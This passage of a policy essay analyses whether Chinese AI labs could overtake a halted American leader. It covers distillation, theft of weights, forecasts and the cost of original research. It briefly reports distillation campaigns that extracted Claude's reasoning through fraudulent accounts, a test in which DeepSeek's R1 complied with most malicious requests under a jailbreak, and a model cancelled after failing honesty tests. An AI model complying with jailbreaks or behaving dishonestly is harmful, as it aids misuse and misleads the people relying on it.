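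Even a modest movement of researchers to the follower could matter, because a good researcher remains useful after parity. New staff raise the follower's own-research rate r, whereas the other channels mostly contribute to δ. In the earlier table, one follower has r = 0.2 and a six-month lag. If recruits raise its r to 0.25 on the day of the halt, it reaches parity a little over a month sooner, and the time from parity to a six-month margin falls from 30 months to 24.

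### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation gets by far the most attention in the argument about China. A follower distilling a leader's model can gain much more from answers with the reasoning written out than from bare answers. In one experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, solved under 1% of a set of school arithmetic problems before training and 3% after training on questions and answers alone. Training on reasoning from American commercial models raised its score to between 52% and 55%. The extra benefit was far smaller on harder competition problems, where the model solved 11% after training on answers alone and 12% to 16% after training with reasoning.

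Developers have therefore tended to hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, and followers try to extract it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By October, Anthropic's allegations covered at least 44.8 million exchanges, most of them by Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP.

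These quantities are large enough to be useful. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens of R1's outputs to train a family of smaller models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot AI and MiniMax could have gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. He considers DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, too small to matter.

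In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that distilling from a stronger model reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably less than tenfold, and called this a weak guess. Part of the evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. To do as well without a teacher, a model would have needed several times more pretraining compute on a set of graduate-level science questions, and roughly hundreds of times more on a mathematics set. Gains on single benchmarks can mislead, so Epoch AI also looked for cases in which the distilled model kept a broad range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only one of the methods used. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.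 These two examples show savings in training data and model size, which don't convert neatly into compute.

Epoch AI adds four caveats:

- Small students lose a lot. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions, its 32-billion-weight student 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-weight student 33.8%.
- Distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere.
- A leader can keep its best models to itself, or sell them only to selected customers.
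- Distillation cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, which depends on the model's own attempts.

The last caveat is the main reason several specialists think outsiders exaggerate the subject. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that a teacher's outputs mostly give a model a good starting point, and that reinforcement learning produces the large gains. DeepSeek had shown with R1 that a lab could skip that starting point, with some loss of efficiency. If Chinese labs lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American labs pay their own experts. On this view, they distill instead because it is cheaper and easier. Lambert similarly describes distillation in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* as most useful for entering a new domain and as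 becoming less important overall. He also thinks Fable 5 came out too late for distillation from it to have helped Kimi K3 much, though this is disputed.

Anthropic disagrees, and says the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted. It has an interest in saying so, since it campaigns for export controls on chips, and extraction would explain why the controls seem not to work. The sceptics have an interest too, since Zyphra also distils other companies' models. But their case is weaker if Anthropic is right that the campaigns also aimed to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, because the Zyphra researcher names the variety and quality of such tasks as a real bottleneck. A stronger model may therefore help with the stage that distillation supposedly can't reach.

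Losing the leader's outputs would probably slow Chinese labs and raise their costs without stopping them. *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnected, expects a temporary setback that would hurt small independent labs most. None of this gives a value for r, because a saving in compute is not a share of progress. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores alone cannot separate the two sources of Chinese gains.

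A halt would leave this channel open as long as the leader kept selling its models. After parity, there would be little left to learn from the leader's model, except in skills where the follower was still behind, which for a lab like Moonshot AI might include hacking. But buying outputs through an interface is also a way of renting compute, as Lambert points out. Even after parity, a follower short of chips could keep using the leader's frozen models, running on American hardware, to clean data or write training problems for as long as anyone would sell it access.

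### When a student beats its teacher

A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, and some students predicted text better than their teachers. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to training on outputs from versions of Opus.

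A group trying to reproduce o1 trained an open Qwen model that beat o1-preview on a mathematics contest, but this doesn't show that the model surpassed its teacher. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) explains that the teacher was o1-mini, which also beats o1-preview on that contest.

Where students do pass their teachers, the extra ability has to come from somewhere else, such as better-chosen data, more training or a larger model. Busbridge and colleagues found that with enough data or compute, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation. They also found that a stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student, and Lambert reports the same problem from practice. (Their method uses the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which commercial interfaces don't provide, so the results carry over only loosely.)

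The DeepSeek team made a similar distinction in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning and another on R1's outputs. The second copy did better on every benchmark. But the team thought that going beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning". A follower might therefore use a halted leader's model to get slightly ahead of the leader, perhaps by one release. To advance the same way again, the follower would need a better teacher model, which it would have to build itself.

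### Stolen weights and secrets

Theft can be the fastest way to catch up. Someone who copied the weights of the leader's best model would match it as soon as they had enough chips to run it, even if the leader had never released it. They could also train it further, or distil it using the full output probabilities, which paying customers never see. This is why Parrack worries about losing the American lead overnight. A halt would not prevent theft, since the weights would still exist and thieves would have longer to try.

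A follower that reaches parity by stealing the leader's model has a very good starting point but no instructions for making a better one. Stolen research secrets could be more useful at that stage. A lab that halts mid-project leaves behind plans for its next model and promising small experiments that it never scaled up. These would give a follower some guidance beyond the level at which the leader stopped, probably for one generation of models. Departing staff could take the same knowledge with them.

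### What remains after the halt and after parity

| Channel | What the follower gets | After the leader halts | After parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Confidence about where to spend | Lasts up to the best result the leader has disclosed | Nothing |
| Hints about the method | Fewer designs to try | Old hints remain, few new ones arrive | Little, unless they concern unfinished work |
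| Papers and code | A recipe to copy | Archive remains; others keep publishing | Some use, from untried ideas and other labs' work |
| Staff | Unwritten know-how and research skill | Continues, and might grow | Still useful |
| Model outputs | Training data and rented compute | Continues while the models are on sale | Little teaching, some rented compute |
| Stolen weights and secrets | The model itself, or the way to build it | Continues | Weights give a good base; plans may give one more step |

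Gan therefore exaggerates slightly by setting diffusion to zero at parity. The gains a follower still gets from the leader at that point are mostly small or temporary. Staff may be an exception, and rented compute could become another if the frozen models were good enough to do much of a lab's research.

A follower that has matched the best public model has no better outputs left to buy, but it may still have a target if the leader has announced what its unreleased models can do or its employees have talked. Labs already keep some models in-house just to produce training data, according to Lambert. In the earlier example, a six-week internal lead took a follower 30 weeks to make up because it knew nothing about the models it was trying to match. It would have needed less time if it had known what those models had achieved and roughly how. If the leader had kept the results completely secret,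 the follower would in effect be doing *unguided research* (research towards a capability that nobody has yet shown to be reachable) even while it was still below the frozen level.

Followers can also learn from one another. The American start-up Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its model Inkling with outputs from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. Several Chinese labs working past the frozen level could share their successes in this way and would probably advance faster than any of them alone. But if they kept publishing their weights, the halted American labs could study every improvement and would have someone to follow when they started again.

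## The overtaking forecast, premise by premise

The case for expecting a follower to overtake a halted leader within months has four steps:

1. The follower is L months behind the leader.
2. It has kept pace with the leader so far.
3. It would go on at that pace if the leader stopped.
4. It would therefore draw level after L months and lead from then on.

A follower that starts six months behind and keeps its pace would match the leader six months into the halt and be six months ahead after a year. But if it gets much of its progress from the leader, it would slow down, which would delay parity a little and make any later lead much smaller.

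### Where the argument fails

Few people dispute the lag, which most estimates from 2026 put at four to eight months for Chinese labs.

"Kept pace" is a fair summary of Chinese labs' progress on two indexes that give different results. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 puts Anthropic's gain at 25 points a year (18 without Mythos Preview), Zhipu AI's at 16, and OpenAI's and Moonshot AI's at about 14 each. By that measure, the best Chinese labs were keeping up with OpenAI but not with Anthropic. On Artificial Analysis's index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, and Moonshot AI would pass Anthropic in February 2027 if both trends held.

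The lag and the record together make a good case that the follower would reach parity. The leader has shown that the frozen level is reachable, the follower has repeatedly reached levels that the leader passed months earlier, and most of the help it used would still be available during a halt. The date of parity is still uncertain, because a follower that depends on the leader slows down as the gap closes.

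To build a lead, the follower would have to keep its pace with nothing left to copy, and neither the lag nor the record is evidence that it could. It would have to choose among ideas that might work and spend resources on the ones that fail. Suppose this made Chinese labs half as fast as the American leaders were. In the constant-speed model, they would be less than two months ahead at the end of a one-year halt, instead of six. At a fifth of the leaders' speed, they would only just have caught up. After a two-year halt, their lead would be about eight months at half speed and less than two and a half at a fifth, compared with 18 months in the four-step argument.

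Chinese labs have recently improved faster than American labs on Artificial Analysis's index, but this doesn't show that they would keep doing so after catching up. scaling01 lists several possible reasons for the speed. Followers can see from the frontier which direction to take, and Chinese labs distil American models. The index covers visible skills that labs can easily train for. The two Chinese labs with the steepest trends may be the ones whose gambles paid off, or the period may have been a lucky one. The benefits of following and distilling would fade as the gap closed, and luck would not last. Training for the tests could continue after parity, but it would raise scores more than general capability.

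The argument also depends on the leader staying halted while its rival overtakes it. Even Lifland would have the United States resume development if talks failed. A leader that saw its rival approaching and could restart quickly would limit any lead to what the rival gained in the meantime. The leader might not notice in time if the rival hid its best models, and that is a better reason for worry than the lag.

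### What officials and forecasters have said

Public statements rarely include all four steps. Some give the size of China's lag, others forecast when it will match a certain level, and others warn that it will pull ahead.

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said on 5 October 2026 that the American lead over China was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that the top Chinese models lagged "by several months or more". Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said the generally accepted figure was about seven months, according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. All three estimates are in calendar time and were made while the leader was still advancing.

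The AI Futures Project estimated in 2026 that if the United States halted, China would start four to eight months behind and need about a year to catch up. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, assumes that the United States keeps going. As the group's *Why America Wins* explains, China stays three to six months behind through 2028 in that scenario and never fully closes the gap, despite stealing algorithms and model weights. The group distinguishes catching up from taking the lead, writing that if China concentrated its chips better than the United States did, it could "establish a lead, or at least catch up".

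The two forecasts also assume followers with very different resources. In the scenario, China pools its chips until a single national project has 10% of the world's AI compute, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The Chinese project therefore has at least half of the leader's compute, whereas Gan had to assume a follower with only 1.7% of the leader's compute to reproduce the one-year estimate. If the two projects were equally skilled and quadrupling compute doubled research speed, as Gan assumes, the pooled project would do research at 70% to 80% of the leader's speed. Starting six months behind, it would reach the halted leader's level in about seven months and be six months ahead roughly eight months after that. If China did pool its chips, the simple overtaking forecast would be much more accurate.

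The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73% chance that a Chinese model will score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index, about the level of Fable 5, by March 2027. The target is fixed, as it would be in a halt, but American labs have kept releasing stronger models, and Chinese labs can learn from those on their way to 160. If the Americans had halted at that level, the last few points would probably have taken longer. Even with this help, the date is uncertain. In April, Sentinel's forecasters expected an open model at the level of Mythos Preview in December 2026 on average, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028.

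Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is about export controls and distillation, and assumes that American labs continue development. In its favourable scenario, tighter policy leaves US models 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. The introduction describes an unfavourable scenario, with Chinese firms "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America". The detailed version of that scenario is milder, with Chinese models a few months behind and slightly less capable. The unfavourable forecast is therefore near-parity, and the word "even" marks overtaking as a step beyond that.

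Recorded Future (2025), a security company, distinguishes more sharply between being close behind and staying ahead. Its analysts estimated in May 2025 that Chinese generative models lagged American ones by three to six months. They still thought China "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States on the timeline China wanted, although its models might do better at times or in some sectors.

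The warnings from politicians are less exact. On CNN on 13 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected an emergency AI moratorium "because China will overlap us", as quoted in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). He presumably meant "overtake" or "lap". *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) summarised the remark as a much broader warning about regulation in general. Two days later, he warned that "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Taken literally, the US would lose its edge as soon as China drew level. He gave no number of months on either occasion. He also told reporters that companies wanting to slow down should do so. However, a voluntary halt by all the leading labs would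 give China the same opening as a compulsory one.

Thiessen (2026) makes the most far-reaching claim. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column of 17 September, he argues that a freeze would give Beijing the advantage and that the United States might never regain it. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks AI can improve so fast that a country could lose "a lead that is never recoverable". Both are concerned that a rival would pass the leader and then extend its own lead.

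| Statement | What the leader does | What the follower does | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | Continues | Trails | About 6 months |
| Chan | Continues | Trails | Several months or more |
| Mahmood, quoted by AEI | Continues | Trails | About 7 months |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 estimate | Halts | Matches | About a year |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* scenario | Continues | Fails to match | 3 to 6 months behind through 2028 |
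| Sentinel | Continues | Matches a fixed level | 73% by March 2027 |
| scaling01, trend lines | Continues | Passes on one index, never on the other | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic, unfavourable scenario | Continues | Nearly matches; the introduction adds passing | 2028 |
| Recorded Future | Continues | Passes at times, without staying ahead | None |
| Johnson, quoted by Reuters | Halts by law | Erases the lead; on CNN, passes | None |
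| Thiessen, with Brose | Slows or halts | Passes, perhaps for good | None |

In these statements, the people who give a number of months are describing a lag or a match, and those who warn that China will pass a halted United States give no number. Anyone who hears both can easily combine them into "China will lead within six months" without noticing the inference that connects them.

A few writers examine that step directly. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. The August essay *America First* starts from a similar point, noting that some people who warn of China overtaking a slower United States also complain that Chinese labs copy American models. The two views are compatible if China depends on the United States for only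 part of its progress. The more heavily it depends, the less likely it is to build a lead soon after a halt.

### Why people merge matching and passing

All the measurements were taken while the follower was behind. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, and the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one throughout. Researchers can fit a line to the Chinese scores and extend it past the American level, but this assumes that the trend continues after parity, when the follower can no longer get ideas from a lab ahead of it.

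In news reports, "catching up", "losing the edge", "taking the lead" and "winning" can all refer to the same event or to quite different ones. Leavy, for instance, says winning could mean either reaching superintelligence first or owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks China already leads in the second sense, since developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. A follower could win in that sense without ever having the most capable model.

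Measuring a lead in calendar time, as the Metaculus forecasting question *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) does, also makes it seem that the length of a pause can be subtracted from the lead. By that reasoning, a six-month pause would erase a six-month lead, and a twelve-month pause would leave the leader six months behind. That subtraction is correct only if the follower always moves at the leader's former pace.

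Estimates of the American lead also differ in what they convert into time. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold advantage in compute as a lead of one to two years, while most comparisons of models give a lead of months. Parrack similarly thinks the real American advantage is several years in compute rather than a few months in research. These figures need not contradict each other, because a country can be six months ahead in its models and two years ahead in the compute needed to build better ones. But only the lead in models can be compared directly with a date of parity.

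A simple number is useful to people on several sides of the debate. Opponents of regulation can cite a lead of a few months as evidence that any delay is dangerous, and supporters of export controls can cite it as a reason to tighten them. It also helps many supporters of a pause argue for a treaty, because a country with a short lead can't safely stop alone. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), thinks a country considering a slowdown must make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. A more careful estimate, with one date for matching the leader and another for passing it by a stated margin, would be harder for any of these groups to use.

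Washington also thought of AI as a race well before anybody proposed a halt. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the aim of US policy became to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence first. It names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the think tanks SCSP, CSET and RAND among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's view. In a race, a runner who draws level can be ahead moments later, and the leader doesn't help those behind. This is a poor description of labs that learn from one another, but people can sincerely believe it, and the fact that a short forecast suits them isn't evidence of bad faith.

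### When parity is enough

Someone worried about national security could accept all of this and still oppose a halt, because several of the dangers begin when a rival matches the leader, or earlier.

Misuse is one danger that exists whether or not the Chinese lab can advance beyond the halted models. If those models could help someone build a biological weapon, a second developer at the same level would make that help available from another source, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

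A follower may do well even without matching the leader. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models one to two years behind the American ones and tries to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. Anthropic also thinks that faster adoption could outweigh having less intelligent models. It adds that a close race would press companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. On this view, a halt does harm by shrinking the gap, and the common forecast is wrong only by the few months between the calendar lag and the catch-up time.

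These arguments have limits too. The country that reaches a capability first has time to prepare for others getting it. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, so a Chinese lab that matched the model a year later would find many of those flaws gone. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would matter so little. If those factors matter as much as Bauschard thinks, neither parity nor a small lead in AI would decide a conflict.

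Brose's argument differs in requiring the follower to overtake the leader. Better AI helps to build the next AI, so whoever is ahead improves faster and the gap widens. If this effect were already strong, the United States should have been pulling steadily away from China, but on most measures the gap has stayed at several months. Either the effect is still weak or diffusion has been cancelling it. If diffusion is that strong, the United States could also benefit from it after being overtaken, most easily if Chinese labs kept publishing their models' weights. They may not, since Anthropic reports that they now seem to be keeping their best models private.

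The argument becomes much stronger if the effect of a lead is about to grow. Astral Codex Ten notes that a lead of a year or two in models would matter enormously if American systems crossed the threshold of superintelligence while Chinese ones were still approaching it, and the same would be true if the positions were reversed. If the leader had halted just below such a threshold, a margin of one month might be enough. A follower advancing at half the leader's former speed could gain that margin within two months of parity, and one advancing at a fifth of that speed could gain it within five. A government that took this seriously would treat the estimated date of parity as a deadline for resuming development. This is a reasonable precaution when nobody knows how fast the follower can advance through its own research, and it doesn't require believing that China would probably be leading within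 six months.

### The opposite error

Even a follower that depends on the leader will eventually pass the level where the leader stopped, if it has any research ability of its own. *America First* comes closest to the opposite view, that such followers would stop for good, but doesn't adopt it. It raises the possibility that slowing American models might be enough to slow AI everywhere without a treaty, and presents this as speculation. That slowdown is plausible, but it doesn't imply that everyone would stop for good.

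Part of the essay's optimism concerns withholding models, which is a different policy from a halt. Its author points out that American labs could delay public releases without slowing their internal work as much. The American lead might then survive or grow. But withholding would not make the most advanced models any safer while they remained inside the labs. A real halt would remove both the new models that keep the leader ahead and the ones that followers copy.

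Measures of how much followers depend on the leader may also overstate what they would lose if it halted. Chinese labs use American outputs partly because doing so is cheap, and the share of their progress that comes from the United States reflects that choice. If there were nothing left to copy, they could move people and compute from reproducing American methods to testing their own ideas. They might be slow at first, but *America First* credits them with several techniques that American labs have since adopted, so they would not be starting from nothing. They might also earn more once they had the best model on the market, and could spend the money on chips.

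In their division of Chinese capability, tilmanr and Schaeffer count domestic chips, talent and data as homegrown. They count smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers returning from the United States and help from American models as US-derived. That list is sensible for deciding what to restrict, but the US-derived items would not all lose their value at parity. A smuggled chip can train an original model as well as a copied one, and a returning researcher still knows how to run experiments. Even if most Chinese capability were American in origin, much of it could still support research beyond the frozen level.

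Anthropic says Chinese labs have world-class talent and are held back chiefly by a shortage of compute. It believes that without export controls, China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. Its account also implies that a halt combined with looser chip sales could turn China from a dependent follower into a fairly capable leader, however much it had copied before.

Heavy dependence would therefore give a halted leader more time, but not an unlimited amount. Even a follower moving at a tenth of the leader's former speed would be six months ahead after a little over six years. That would leave ample time for a pause of a year or two, but perhaps not for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are needed to make the risk very small.

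## The cost of research with no one ahead

Once a follower catches up with the halted leader, it has to find out for itself which ideas are worth building. How much this slows the follower depends on how much of a frontier lab's effort goes into that search.

### Why the search is expensive

Frontier labs try out ideas on small models first because those tests use less compute, but some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and others show little benefit until the model is large. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves more compute the larger the training run. A lab therefore has to repeat its most promising tests at larger and larger sizes, and may learn only from the final run whether an idea works. Scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones, reduce this risk but don't remove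 it.

Being the first to train a model of a new size also creates engineering problems. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a podcast quoted in *GPT 4.5* that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with quite the same software it used for GPT-4. No single cluster of chips was large enough, so the team had to spread the training over several.

A lab with nobody ahead also can't be sure its goal is reachable. If its first five ideas fail, it can't tell whether to try a sixth or give up.

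In the same podcast, from April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked how many people it would take to train GPT-4 again from scratch. Hundreds had worked on the original, but the company's engineers thought five to ten would now be enough (Fedotkin, 2025, *OpenAI engineers*). Daniel Selsam, one of the researchers, called knowing that something is possible "a huge cheat code" (Okemwa, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*). An outside follower would save less, though, because OpenAI's engineers had the complete training recipe and tools that had improved for two more years.

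### Ten directions against two

Suppose that testing one research direction takes 9 units of compute and a final training run takes 10. The leader tests ten directions and finds one that works, so it uses 90 units on tests and 10 on the final run, or 100 in total. The follower hears roughly which direction worked but not the details. It tests two versions of that direction and then does its own final run, using 28 units in total.

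Now the leader halts and the follower catches up. The follower has ten possible directions for its next step and no leader to narrow them down, so the step takes 100 units, more than three and a half times as many as its steps took before.

The difference grows if some goals are out of reach. Suppose half the goals can't be reached by any of the ten directions. The lab spends 90 units on each of these before it finds that out, so it spends an average of 190 units per success. While it was following, it avoided such dead ends because it only pursued goals that the leader had already reached.

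Research time rises less than cost, because a lab can run tests side by side. Suppose a test takes two months and a final run takes three. The leader has enough chips to run all ten tests at once, so each step takes it five months. The follower can run two tests at once, so it also needed five months when it had only two to run. With no one ahead, it needs five rounds to run all ten tests, or 13 months including the final run. If it stops testing as soon as something works, it needs three rounds on average, or nine months in all. Its speed therefore falls to between 0.38 and 0.56 of the leader's.

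### Full-size runs that disappointed

In this example, a failed final run would add only 10 units to the cost of a step but three months to the schedule. Journalists have documented several such failures at the largest companies.

OpenAI began work on a model called Arrakis in late 2022, hoping to run ChatGPT at lower cost, according to Victor and Holmes in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback*. Its design was sparse, meaning that only part of the network processes each input. The design did well in early tests but poorly in the large model, for reasons The Decoder describes as unclear. OpenAI's leaders dropped the project by the middle of 2023, after a month of attempted fixes. Google was already using sparse designs, which gave OpenAI some assurance that the idea could work, but OpenAI still could not make its own version work at full size.

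Orion, which OpenAI intended as the successor to GPT-4, was a larger disappointment. The Wall Street Journal described its troubles on 20 December 2024 in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024). OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months. Each time, new problems appeared and the model fell short of the researchers' hopes, according to PYMNTS's summary, *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. The Journal put the cost of a six-month run at roughly half a billion dollars. Microsoft had expected the model by the middle of 2024, but OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025, as GPT-4.5. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's staff described similar disappointment with the Gemini model they were developing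 at the time.

A lab with nobody ahead has only its own tests to measure progress, and one of Orion's problems shows how these can mislead. The team measured progress partly by how well the model predicted OpenAI's private code, which it assumed the model had never seen. The results looked promising, but partway through the run the team realised that some of this code was copied from public sources. According to *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), the model was reproducing what it had memorised. A follower that made this mistake could compare its model with a rival's and soon see that something was wrong.

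Research gains can also shrink when a lab turns a model into a product. In December 2024 OpenAI published impressive results for the model that became o3, but two people involved told Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati that the gains largely vanished when researchers made a version that could chat with customers.

Meta had a worse failure with Llama 4 Behemoth. In May 2025 it delayed the model until the autumn or later, in a year when it planned to spend about $72 billion on capital projects, mostly for AI, according to Fortune (2025). Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, reports that by July Meta had finished training Behemoth but had stopped testing it because it performed poorly. Patel and colleagues trace the failure to several untested choices. Meta processed long texts in separate blocks, which weakened the model's reasoning across them, and lacked the tests that would have revealed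 this. Midway through the training run, it also changed its main source of web data and a central part of the network's design. Its next major model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026, a year after the smaller Llama 4 models, and after Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods from scratch, according to Fortune (2026). Meta was behind the frontier at the time and could have copied more conventional designs, but it ran into trouble where it departed from them.

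Some failures have little to do with being first. Hardware problems kept DeepSeek, a follower, from completing a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra failed on safety and honesty rather than ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A follower with looser standards might have released such a model.

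We can't estimate a failure rate from these cases, because companies announce their successes and outsiders hear of failures only when someone talks. But the cases do give an idea of the cost. OpenAI could absorb the setback with Orion because it was also pursuing reasoning models, which soon advanced the frontier faster than before. A small follower could not have funded both efforts. Half a billion dollars is more than twice what Zhipu AI spent on research compute in a year.

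### How labs divide their compute

That comparison is possible because Zhipu AI and MiniMax had to disclose their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two companies with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI. They estimated how much of each company's total spending on research compute went into the final training runs of its released models. For the Chinese labs, they estimated the cost of each run from the number of arithmetic operations it needed, using assumptions about how fully the chips were used and what they cost to rent.

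| Company and period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Zhipu AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The contrast between these companies is smaller than in the worked example, where the leader puts 10% of its compute into the final run, much like OpenAI, and the follower puts in 36%. MiniMax falls between the two, and Zhipu AI is close to OpenAI. Even MiniMax's share may be misleading, since Denain and Wu attribute about 40% of its final-run spending to a single video model. Without its video models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research. Denain and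 Wu conclude that three companies are too few to show whether followers need less experimentation.

A lab that can learn from others may still spend most of its compute on something other than final runs because imitation itself takes experiments. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 American manufacturing industries about how firms learned about their competitors' technology. On average, the managers rated a firm's own independent research as the most effective way, at 5.0 out of 7 for new products. Licensing came next for processes, and hiring the rival's researchers rated only about 4. One manager remarked that working out what a competitor had done could also help the firm's research in areas where it was not copying anyone.

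Whatever the mix of copying and original work, the spending suggests that these Chinese labs have the staff and software to run many experiments. They could redirect both to original work once they had nobody to copy. A lab that had only trained on another company's outputs would first have to hire the staff and build the software.

The accounts are also incomplete. OpenAI's figure comes from documents it showed investors in September 2024, and the last quarter was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. Assuming one year or three instead would change the share for final runs to 12% or 8%, which makes little difference here. Zhipu AI's figure covers compute it rented but not hardware it owns. At all three companies, "other" compute includes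 generating training data and building models that were never for sale, so not all of it is search.

Since then, more of the cost of staying at the frontier seems to have moved into work outside the final training run. OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

### What imitation costs in other industries

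In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of how much imitation saves. They chose, more or less at random, 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the researchers relied on detailed estimates from the innovating company. They counted every cost of developing and introducing the product, from applied research to the start of marketing, and considered only legal imitation.

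Imitating a product cost 65% as much as inventing it, on average, and took 70% as long, according to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For about half of the products, though, the imitator paid either less than 40% or more than 90% of the innovator's cost. For one product in seven, it paid at least as much as the innovator. In many of those cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience in the field, which patents did not disclose and rivals could not easily get.

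For this purpose, 65% is probably too high. The innovator and the imitator both had to build a plant and launch a product, and those costs push the ratio towards 100%. If they were the same for both and made up half of the innovator's total, the imitator spent 70% less on research and development. The sample also included only products that reached the market, so it left out projects that failed earlier. If failed projects raised the innovator's cost per success by half, the ratio would fall from 65% to 43%.

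Levin and colleagues partly avoided the first problem by asking about the cost of imitation as a share of the innovator's spending on research and development. For the median industry, this share was in the 51–75% band for a major unpatented product and the 26–50% band for a typical one. Patents raised the cost. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a study of Swiss firms, also found that patents make imitation slower and more expensive, and that products that cost more to imitate take longer to imitate. Levin's American figures are managers' opinions about their industries, and managers within the same industry disagreed so much that most cost differences between industries were not statistically significant.

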